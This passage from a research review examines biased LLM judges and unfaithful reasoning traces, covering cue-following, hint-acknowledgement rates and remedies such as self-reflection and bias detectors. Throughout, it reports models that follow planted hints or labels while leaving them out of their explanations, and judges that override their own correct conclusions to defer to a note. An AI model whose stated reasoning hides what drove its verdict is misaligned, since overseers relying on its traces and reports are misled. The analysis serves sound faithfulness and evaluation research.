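Another language model compared each changed verdict with the judge's run without the note. For the two Claude judges, it classed 67% and 75% of the harmful changes as cases where the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then overrode it. In the remaining cases, the judge invented support for the note or stopped investigating as soon as it found something that agreed with the note. Inventing support is closest to rationalization, and it was more common in the smaller judges, whose failures were spread across all three types. These shares are approximate because the classifier is itself a judge model.

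Harmful changes were also more common when the Claude judges took more steps to investigate (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), but less common when the two open-weight judges did (−0.27 and −0.12). These results show that a judge can gather evidence without acting on it. They don't show that investigating makes a judge more deferential, because harder items probably take more steps.

### How much the published traces can bear

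The audit gives only a few selected examples, and their text is not verbatim. In a third example, about the location of a pear, the text between R1's thinking markers refers to "the model" in the third person, so Wang and colleagues evidently replaced part of the trace with their own commentary. They also present the single Corelli trace as showing bias in both R1 and R1-70b, though the two models are very unlikely to have written the same words.

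Neither the Corelli trace nor the emancipation trace is paired with a trace R1 wrote for the same question without the cue. The two Corelli answers are nearly equivalent, so R1 might often have chosen A without the cue, for the same reasons. The examples illustrate two ways a verdict can go wrong, but they don't show how common either is.

For THEATER, the benchmark of counterfeit reasoning, Wang and colleagues compared six traces from R1 and QwQ-32B with traces on the same questions without the inserted text. They marked expressions of doubt and confidence, and concluded that short inserted phrases such as "wait" suppress doubt, while the model treats longer arguments as its own thoughts.

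| Model and question | Inserted text | Marks of doubt | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, whether the deep web is mostly illegal | "wait...wait...wait..." | 2 → 0 | Same |
| QwQ, importance of proteins | "Let me think." | 4 → 1 | Same |
| R1, best restaurant nearby | "However, on the second thought." | 1 → 0 | Changes |
| R1, best restaurant nearby | Claim that many experts prefer A | 1 → 1 | Changes |
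| R1, enthalpy of a compound | Steps of a calculation | 2 → 2 | Not shown |
| QwQ, Gibbs energy of phenol | Flawed calculation | 3 → 1 | Not shown |

The counts of doubt are unreliable. In the deep-web trace without the phrase, one "doubt" mark is on the conclusion that the deep web is not mostly illegal. In the trace with the phrase, an equivalent conclusion counts as a mark of confidence. In the protein example, the two options changed places between the runs, so QwQ chose the same correct statement both times when it answered B without the phrase and A with it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that the final answer flipped to the wrong option in this set of examples. This makes it more likely that some of THEATER's low robustness rates come from comparing the letters instead of the statements they label.

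The restaurant question is the most informative. Answer A explains that the AI does not know the user's location and offers to search if the user provides an address. Answer B explains that an AI has no physical location. Without any inserted text, R1 leans towards B because it is accurate. When "However, on the second thought." is inserted after answer A, R1's trace begins with a resolution to reflect more carefully and never mentions the phrase. R1 then prefers A because it moves the conversation forward, so its criterion has changed from accuracy to helpfulness.

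When the prompt includes the claim about experts, R1 mentions them, writes that it needs to reason through the question, and makes almost the same argument for A. It then adds that experts probably prefer A because it is "solution-oriented", giving a motive to people the prompt never described. This looks like the Corelli case. However, helpfulness is a good reason to prefer A, and R1 gave it under two quite different cues. Only repeated traces could show whether it also gives that reason in some runs without a cue.

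The borrowed wording is easier to verify but harder to interpret. On the enthalpy question, R1 copied a sentence of the inserted text almost word for word, but the text describes a standard method, so copying it was not a mistake. On the phenol question, the inserted calculation gives −42 kJ/mol, which matches neither option, and the published trace stops before QwQ decides. Both examples show that inserted text can enter a trace, but neither shows that it changed a verdict. THEATER also counts seven or eight shared keywords as a sign of absorption, but any two texts about the same calculation would share that many.

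OpenAI does not release the raw traces of its reasoning models, so outsiders can't make this comparison for them. They also can't check what o1's traces contained when short phrases lowered its accuracy on preference tasks.

### How often models mention a hint

Research on unfaithful explanations began with Turpin and colleagues in 2023. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) summarizes their result: when models were biased towards an answer, their step-by-step explanations justified it without mentioning the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models for the same problem by placing hints in the prompt. A faithful trace should mention a hint that changes the answer, and the acknowledgement rate is the share of such cases in which it does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in as few as 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

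Newer measurements vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 exam questions with six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models mentioned hints that appealed to consistency least often (35.5%), followed by hints about what the user believed (53.9%). Hints about the user's belief resemble bandwagon or authority cues, since they also report somebody's opinion.

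What a model writes while thinking can also differ from what it tells the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the thinking trace with the visible answer in 10,506 cases from the same runs where the model gave the hinted wrong answer. The two differed over the hint in 55.4% of cases, with rates of 23.7% for R1, 43.7% for QwQ-32B and 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A developer who reads only a judge's short explanation may miss what the trace contains. The hint may not have influenced the model in some of these cases, because a model can pick the hinted wrong answer by its own mistake. Including such cases lowers the measured acknowledgement rate, since there is no influence to acknowledge.

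Reasoning training seems to make models mention planted cues more often. According to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models described the influence of cues such as a Stanford professor's opinion in 59% of cases, against 7% for non-reasoning models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* then searched for biases that nobody had planted, such as a preference for certain applicants by race or gender. It compared two models with the same base, one of them trained by reinforcement learning to reason, and found that each had three biases it never mentioned. These counts are small, but they suggest that tests with conspicuous hints may overstate how open reasoning models are about ordinary biases.

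*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint only when checking its finished answer, so searching traces for mentions of the hint would wrongly count it as an influence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) therefore distinguishes acknowledging a user's preference from stating a commitment to act on it. By that standard, the Corelli trace acknowledges the majority, while the emancipation trace commits to following the professor. The labels depend on which model assigns them. Of the two judge models used, one found more stated commitments than the other in every model tested.

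### Position and hints in a medical study

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested how position and hints affect ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the same 100 medical exam questions for both tests. In the position test, the prompt included three worked examples whose correct answer was always B. Turpin and colleagues had found earlier models susceptible to position, but the three newer models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. None of their explanations mentioned position, but because it had almost no influence, leaving it out does not make them unfaithful.

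When the prompt included a sentence stating that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. Claude still followed the hint about as often as they did, so mentioning a cue does not protect a model from it. Following the hint is partly obedience, because it came from the person who wrote the prompt, but that does not explain why the other two models left it out.

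Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the stated reasons mattered. They deleted the words that a reasoning step had quoted from the question, rather than editing the reasoning itself, and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, but a diagnosis that rests on several symptoms can survive the loss of one even if the model used all of them. Afolabi and colleagues report that deletions repaired wrong answers at a higher rate than they damaged right ones. But the repair rate is based on the 8 to 14 questions that each model first got wrong, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

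### Judges that leave out the label

Two studies directly measured whether judges acknowledge what influences their choices. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of answers and pairs of short stories. Each text had a label stating who wrote it or when. Swapping the labels "written in 2025" and "written in 1950" changed the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first text by 30 percentage points for explanations of factual topics and 16 for stories. Neither model mentioned a label when explaining its choices, citing clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

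The follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), extended the test to six general models and more labels. Most of the models again almost never mentioned the labels. On the stories, the date label shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, but the model never mentioned the date. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B were exceptions on the factual explanations. They mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, and their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. A recent date can be a fair reason to trust a factual explanation, so these two judges may have been using it openly as evidence. It is a poor reason to prefer a story, and on the stories they mentioned it in 0% and 5% of cases.

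Both studies asked for the verdict first and a brief reason afterwards, so the written reason could not have caused the verdict. Their results are clear evidence of rationalization after the fact, but weak evidence about reasoning models, which write before they decide. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that wrote their reasoning first, and found that they had already chosen an answer in that reasoning and the verdict only copied it. For such judges, the question is what happens before they choose.

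### Text that comes after the decision

A trace can be long and still contain little that affects the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the traces of three reasoning models after every sentence and made the model answer at each cut. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain:

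$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

The gain was usually abrupt. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest step was typically 4.6 times as large as the next one. The boundary fell after 13% to 23% of the trace for a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The remaining text often included hedging and rechecking, but the model's confidence in its final answer hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues call this text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the decision without affecting it.

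They confirmed the difference by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The table shows how often the model kept its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changed before the boundary | Changed after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The later text had some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers. The model could still see the undamaged reasoning that had led to its answer, which made that answer easier to keep when the later text was changed.

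Even if the end of a trace has no effect on the answer, the whole trace is not necessarily a rationalization. The earlier reasoning produced the answer, and the model often considered and dropped other answers along the way. But Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning clearly helped, dropped questions the model could answer correctly without it, and used only mathematics, logic and science questions. A judge comparing two similar chat answers can pick one immediately, so rationalization is most likely in the kind of case they left out.

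Other evidence suggests that models sometimes decide on an answer in advance. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicted models' final answers from their internal activations before the models wrote any reasoning. Shifting those activations towards a wrong answer could change the final answer. The written reasoning then contained false premises, conclusions that did not follow, or both.

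### When reasoning overrules the first guess

A model's first guess does not have to determine its final answer. *The First Impression Problem*, which traced overthinking to that guess, measured it by ending the thinking phase immediately and collecting 64 direct answers to each question. Comparing these with the answers given after full reasoning shows how often reasoning changed the guess. The table gives R1's accuracy.

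| Task | First guess | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a word | 55.8% | 99.2% |
| Logic puzzles | 29.4% | 54.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 3.3% | 76.7% |

On the mathematics problems, R1 went from 1 correct answer out of 30 to 23. A model that only found reasons for its first guess could not have improved this way.

The guess did affect how long the models reasoned. Traces were 21% to 43% longer when the guess differed more from the reasoned answer. In a 14-billion-parameter distillation of R1, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached an answer. This shortened the text that followed by 31% to 53%, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. Apparently, the model had kept returning to the question after it finished reasoning, and this renewed its first guess.

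All three tasks have solutions that a model can work out. A judge comparing two similar chat answers may find no reason to change its initial preference. Researchers could test this by collecting direct verdicts with and without a cue and comparing them with verdicts given after reasoning.

### Four tests to separate the explanations

The hypotheses about thinking lead to different predictions about a judge and its trace. Open deference needs its own column because it is neither checking nor rationalizing.

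| Test | Reasoning resists the cue | Cue acts outside the trace | Trace rationalizes | Trace openly defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the verdict move beyond chance? | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the trace give the cue as its reason? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Do the criteria change with the cue? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Does editing the trace change the verdict? | Yes | No | Depends | Yes |

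The last test could give either result for a rationalizing trace. If the judge has already settled on a verdict and writes the trace only to justify it, editing the trace won't change the verdict. If the cue makes the judge adopt new criteria and those criteria determine the verdict, editing them will change it. The Corelli trace could be an example of either.

Audits have often applied the first test to reasoning judges, but few have repeated a judgment unchanged to measure how often it changes by chance. For the second test, the two studies by Marioriyad and colleagues provide numbers for general judges, and the classification by Brown and colleagues provides them for judges with tools. For judges that write long thinking traces, the audit and THEATER offer only examples.

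Tapwal and colleagues come closest to the third test. Their judges ranked pairs of summaries, one from an older extraction program and one from a language model, with true, swapped or no labels. When the verdict stayed the same, the researchers measured how much the explanation changed, using the distance $\delta = (1 - \cos)/2$ between numerical representations of the two texts. The explanations shifted substantially towards the labels. The formula does not subtract the distance between two explanations written without labels, so part of the shift could be ordinary variation. Ebadian and colleagues found reasoning judges that reversed their criteria when the answer order changed, but did not count such reversals across the benchmark.

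None of these studies edits a judge's own trace and reruns the verdict. Tu and colleagues altered the chains of thought in the answers being judged. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) copied internal activations into 41 judges from a run with the two answers swapped. In 39 of them, this reversed most verdicts at some depth of the network, which locates the decision but doesn't show whether the written reasoning contributed to it. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) comes closer. It tested a diffusion model that checks factual claims. Diffusion models can fill in words in any order, so the researchers could set a wrong verdict in advance and let the model write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. The model usually settled on a verdict early, but that verdict still depended heavily on the quality of the justification.

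A version of the fourth test for reasoning judges would combine prompts and traces from different runs. Let $V(c,t)$ be the share of verdicts for the answer that the cue favours, where $c$ is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and $t$ is 1 if the judge wrote the trace with the cue present. The total effect then splits into two parts:

$$V(1,1) - V(0,0) = \underbrace{[V(1,1) - V(1,0)]}_{\text{through the trace}} + \underbrace{[V(1,0) - V(0,0)]}_{\text{outside the trace}}.$$

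Suppose the judge chooses the favoured answer in 40% of cases without the cue and 65% with it. If adding the cue to the prompt while keeping the trace written without it gives 45%, then 20 of the 25 points come from changes in the trace. The bias would then affect the verdict mainly through the reasoning, and the trace would not just be a justification written afterwards.

The researcher would have to cut off each trace before the verdict, because otherwise the judge would copy that verdict. The experiment requires a model whose thinking text the researcher can supply, such as R1 or QwQ.

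## Asking judges to check themselves, and other remedies

If deliberation protects a judge from irrelevant cues, telling it to check its own reasoning for bias should also help. Wang and colleagues tested this in the April 2025 audit and again in THEATER, the benchmark of counterfeit reasoning. Their conclusions seem to conflict. In the audit they call self-reflection particularly effective for reasoning models, but in THEATER they report that it lowered those models' accuracy on a preference set by up to 8 points.

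### What R1 gained from instructions

In the April audit, Wang and colleagues added one of three texts to the judge's standing instructions. The self-reflection text told the judge to check whether it was biased and, if so, adjust its reasoning, but didn't name any particular bias. The targeted text named the known biases and gave advice on each, such as forming an opinion before looking at what others think. The worked-examples text contained five solved questions for each bias, with an explanation of why the cue should not count.

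They tested the remedies on 100 items each from Truthy-DPO and Chemistry. The table gives R1's accuracy.

| Cue and set | No cue | Cue alone | Self-reflection | Biases named | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, Truthy-DPO | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| False majority, Chemistry | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Invented expert, Truthy-DPO | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
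| Invented expert, Chemistry | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Self-reflection helped most clearly in the invented-expert test on Chemistry, where it recovered 9 of the 13 points that R1 had lost. The 11-point gain under the false majority is harder to interpret. R1's accuracy without a cue was unusually low in that test, so the gain may only have brought R1 back to its usual level. On Truthy-DPO, self-reflection recovered about half of the accuracy lost under the false majority, and naming the biases recovered all of it.

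Self-reflection had little effect on position bias. On Truthy-DPO, R1's accuracy went from 0.74 to 0.72 with the correct answer first and from 0.78 to 0.80 with it second. But R1 had almost no position bias on this set before self-reflection. Its 25-point gap was on Emerton, where Wang and colleagues did not test the remedies. A judge that sees only one order also can't directly check whether it would have chosen differently in the other.

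The audit's own results don't support the claim that self-reflection suits reasoning models better. Averaged over the two cues and the two sets in the table, self-reflection raised accuracy by 9 points for the two reasoning models and by 8 for the three general ones.

### Why THEATER seemed to find the opposite

The self-reflection text in THEATER is longer and includes questions about whether superficial features are influencing the judge, whether its reasoning is thorough and whether it has considered all the relevant information. The 8-point loss comes from Truthy-DPO with the phrase "However, on the second thought" between the two answers, where the average for the ten reasoning models fell from 0.69 to 0.61.

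The whole loss comes from o1-mini, whose accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.20 with self-reflection, while the average of the other nine models stayed at about 0.65. Its 0.99 was already suspect because the correct answer always came first. With self-reflection, it chose the second answer in 80% of cases, so either its position preference reversed or the program misread its replies. Either way, the drop isn't evidence that reflection harms reasoning models in general.

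Wang and colleagues report separate accuracies under self-reflection for the phrases "Let me think" and "However, on the second thought", but the two figures are identical for 14 of the 17 models on Truthy-DPO and 14 on Chemistry. Separate runs at temperature 0.7 would not match so often. The team probably used one set of results for both phrases, so THEATER provides less evidence on self-reflection than the number of rows suggests.

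Comparing R1 alone across the two audits removes most of the apparent conflict. The table gives its accuracy without and with the self-reflection text.

| Text in the prompt | Audit | Truthy-DPO | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| False majority | April | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.92 |
| Invented expert | April | 0.68 → 0.66 | 0.78 → 0.87 |
| One-line endorsement | THEATER | 0.39 → 0.44 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
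| Short phrase (average of three) | THEATER | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.79 → 0.84 |

If a fifth of the verdicts on 100 items change, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 4.5 points. The Truthy-DPO changes in both audits are all within two standard errors of zero. On Chemistry, three of the four changes are gains.

Some differences between the audits remain. The closest match in THEATER to a false majority is the one-line endorsement, where self-reflection raised R1's score by 5 points on Truthy-DPO and lowered it by 6 on Chemistry. The short phrases did R1 little harm, so reflection had little to repair. Chemistry questions had ten options in April and two in THEATER, which changes how often an unsure judge guesses correctly. The averages also cover different models. THEATER's ten reasoning models include small distillations of R1, which score close to chance on some datasets.

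THEATER supports one part of the April conclusion. With the short phrases on Chemistry, self-reflection raised the average accuracy of reasoning models by 4 to 10 points, but changed that of general models by only −2 to +1 points. This fits the idea that reflection helps when a model can rework the problem.

### No test without a cue

Neither audit measured the effect of the added instructions on prompts without a cue. A rise in accuracy could therefore mean that the cue influences the judge less, that the judge is more accurate in general, or that it has become biased against whichever answer the cue supports.

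Let $A(c,m)$ be a judge's accuracy, where $c$ is 1 if the cue is present and $m$ is 1 if the remedy is. The remedy's effect on the bias is

$$[A(1,1) - A(0,1)] - [A(1,0) - A(0,0)].$$

On Truthy-DPO, R1's accuracy is 0.63 without a false majority and 0.50 with one, a drop of 13 points. Worked examples raise its accuracy with the false majority to 0.75, but nobody measured its accuracy with the examples and no false majority. If that is also 0.75, the examples removed the bias and made R1 a better judge. If it is still 0.63, the false majority now raises R1's accuracy by 12 points, because R1 penalizes popular answers.

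Distrust is the more likely explanation. In the published examples for the majority and expert cues, the cue always supports a wrong option. A judge that learned to reject whatever the majority prefers would be right every time in a two-answer test built the same way. With the examples, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, V3 and R1 all scored 11 or 12 points above their accuracy without any cue. The examples for answer order, where there is no claim to reject, lowered R1's accuracy from 0.74 to 0.62 when the correct answer came first. A judge trained to distrust popularity is still easy to manipulate, since anyone can falsely claim that the majority prefers a rival's answer.

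Reasoning models in THEATER averaged 0.76 on Chemistry with no inserted phrase, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a phrase and the self-reflection text. Cancelling the phrase's effect would only have returned the models to 0.76, so it can't explain the extra 9 to 11 points. Self-reflection may have made the models more accurate on chemistry in general, which is useful but is not evidence of less bias.

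### Restating the anchor

Kraishan's study of thinking budgets, *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found that more thinking did not reliably reduce bias. Kraishan also tested a one-line instruction against anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. When models were told to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five items and in five of the seven models.

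The instruction lowered the average anchoring score of 0.163 by 0.015, or about a tenth. With five items, the result just misses the usual threshold for significance ($p = .057$). A sign test on five items can't give a two-sided $p$ below .0625 even when all five agree, so only a larger set of items could settle the question. Kraishan compared the new answers with the original control answers, which the models gave without the instruction. The two audits have the same gap, because restating numbers might also change a model's answer when there is no anchor.

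Kraishan did not test the instruction on judges. Restating a cue also doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore it. In its trace on the Corelli question, R1 mentioned the 90% majority and then generated reasons to agree with it.

### A separate model that looks for bias

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, used a separate model to check the judge. This detector reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, writes a short analysis, and labels the verdict biased or unbiased. If it labels the verdict biased, the judge sees the analysis and decides again. The researchers made the detectors by training distilled versions of R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,670 analyses written by a larger reasoning model.

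They tested the detector with eight general models as judges, on length, answer order, false majorities and emotional tone. The 8B version raised average accuracy by 37 points on length, 10 on false majorities and 9 on tone. For answer order, it raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by 7 points. The length test was extreme, since the correct answer was a bare number and the wrong one was a full worked solution averaging 139 tokens. A judge that prefers an answer with its working shown is not obviously biased, though it should check the result of a mathematics problem.

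The gains were smaller on benchmarks that Yang and colleagues had not built. On LLMBar and JudgeBench, the 8B detector raised average accuracy by 1 to 2 points under the length and majority cues, and the 14B version raised it by 5 to 11 points.

They also tested whether a detector had only learned to oppose the cue. In one diagnostic set the majority was always right, and in another the longer answer was always right. A detector trained only on yes-or-no labels misclassified most of these verdicts, while one trained on written analyses stayed accurate. The two prompt audits lacked this kind of control.

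A prompt telling Llama 3.1 70B to avoid specific biases raised its scores by at most 2.4 points on any of the four, compared with R1's 18-point gain from the targeted text. This comparison overstates the difference, because the false majority hardly affected this Llama model even without the prompt.

An appendix to *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* gives the detector's accuracy on a test set where half the verdicts were biased. The 8B version caught 78% of the biased verdicts and wrongly flagged about 14% of the unbiased ones. R1, without special training, caught 91% but wrongly flagged 39%. The small distillations scored between 44% and 56% before training, about the same as guessing. R1 can therefore recognise many of another judge's biased verdicts when asked to look for them, but it also flags too many unbiased ones.

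In use, biased verdicts are rarer than half. If a share $\pi$ of verdicts is biased, and the detector catches a share $r$ of them and wrongly flags a share $w$ of the rest, then the share of its warnings that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)w}.$$

The false majority turned about 12.5% of verdicts from right to wrong. At that rate, 44% of the 8B detector's warnings and 25% of R1's would be correct. Larger judges such as GPT-4o and V3 more often kept their verdict after a warning, which limits both the harm from false warnings and the benefit from correct ones.

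### Debate among judges

Debate is another form of deliberation, spread over several models. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a judge scored two answers, and a critic that had been encouraged to disagree challenged the scores. The judge could revise its scores over three rounds. One of the four judges was a reasoning model, a 32B model distilled from R1.

The table shows the share of verdicts on 480 MT-Bench pairs that stayed the same when the prompt changed, before debate and after one round of debate. In the last column, the change was an instruction to reason through the task independently before judging.

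| Judge | Critic | Order swapped | Answer padded | False majority | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation | Itself | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.74 → 0.65 | 0.73 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.72 |
| R1 distillation | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 → 0.59 | 0.74 → 0.64 | 0.73 → 0.64 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Itself | 0.82 → 0.72 | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.88 → 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Itself | 0.79 → 0.67 | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.67 | 0.84 → 0.73 |
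| Llama 3.3 70B | Itself | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.78 → 0.76 | 0.82 → 0.69 |

Two further rounds mostly failed to reverse the fall. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but they report robustness rates without a repeat baseline, so their results can't distinguish bias from instability. A debate includes several generated texts, so chance can affect it more than a single verdict. The table suggests that chance matters. If debate made judges defer more to a false majority, the rates in that column should fall sharply, but they fell by 5 points on average, the least of the four columns. The rates in the column with no misleading cue fell the most, by 12 points.

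A design in which the judges don't debate did better. Ma and colleagues collected independent verdicts from several judges and had a "meta-judge" read them and write a final one. With all four models in the pool and GPT-4o-mini as meta-judge, stability on a set of preference pairs rose from 0.79 to 0.85 when the order of the answers changed, but only from 0.74 to 0.75 when the prompt included a false majority. Judges with different position preferences can correct one another, but a false majority in the prompt biases them all in the same direction.

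They also replaced the critic with a model they had modified to ignore answer order. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's stability under reordering on MT-Bench was 0.83, compared with 0.79 when it judged alone and 0.65 after it debated itself. Llama 3.3 gained less than a point on MT-Bench and lost nearly 4 points on the preference pairs.

### Both orders and a cleaner prompt

With procedural remedies, the developer runs each comparison in both orders and deletes cues before the judge reads the prompt, so the remedies don't depend on the judge recognising its own bias. The appendix by Yang and colleagues helps show what each step can achieve. For pairs with recorded user preferences, it sorts the eight judges' verdicts by whether they were correct before and after a change. The table gives percentages, and the first row adds up to less than 100 because one judge's counts are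 incomplete.

| Change | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 53 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| False majority added | 54 | 13 | 1 | 33 |

Judging each pair in both orders reveals the 23% of verdicts that changed with the order. A developer can treat these as ties or send them to a person or a stronger judge. The remaining verdicts are right about 71% of the time, compared with 65% when judging each pair once. The 22% that were wrong in both orders go undetected, although noisy labels probably account for some of them. Running both orders also doubles the cost, and it can leave many hard comparisons undecided. It can't remove the effect of a cue attached to an answer, such as a false majority or an invented citation, because the cue moves with the answer.

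Deleting the majority claim from the prompt would raise the judges' average accuracy by 11.6 points in this test, since adding it lowered accuracy by that much. The 8B detector recovered 9.9 of those points. Deletion can't fix the third of verdicts that were wrong with or without the claim. A developer who has real votes loses nothing by withholding them from the judge, because they can be combined with the verdict afterwards, with the developer controlling their weight.

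Authorship and revision history are just as easy to leave out when they appear in the prompt's labels. Neutral labels would have removed the cue in the experiment by Betley and colleagues, where a coding agent favoured answers attributed to Claude 3 Opus. Showing only the final version of an answer removes both the claim that someone improved it and the flattering comparison with a weaker draft. But with neutral labels, a judge may still identify the author from the writing style.

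Claims inside an answer are harder to handle. An answer may say that experts agree with it, cite a book or describe its own careful checking. Deleting these passages changes the text being judged, and real citations help make an answer good. A filter that checks whether each source exists would be better than one that removes every citation, though a real source may still not support the claim.

Developers can delete only the cues they have identified, and an automated search by Lai and colleagues found dozens of biases that are not on the usual list. Wang and colleagues recommend self-reflection for unidentified biases because the prompt doesn't need to name them, but so far they have tested it only on biases they already knew about.
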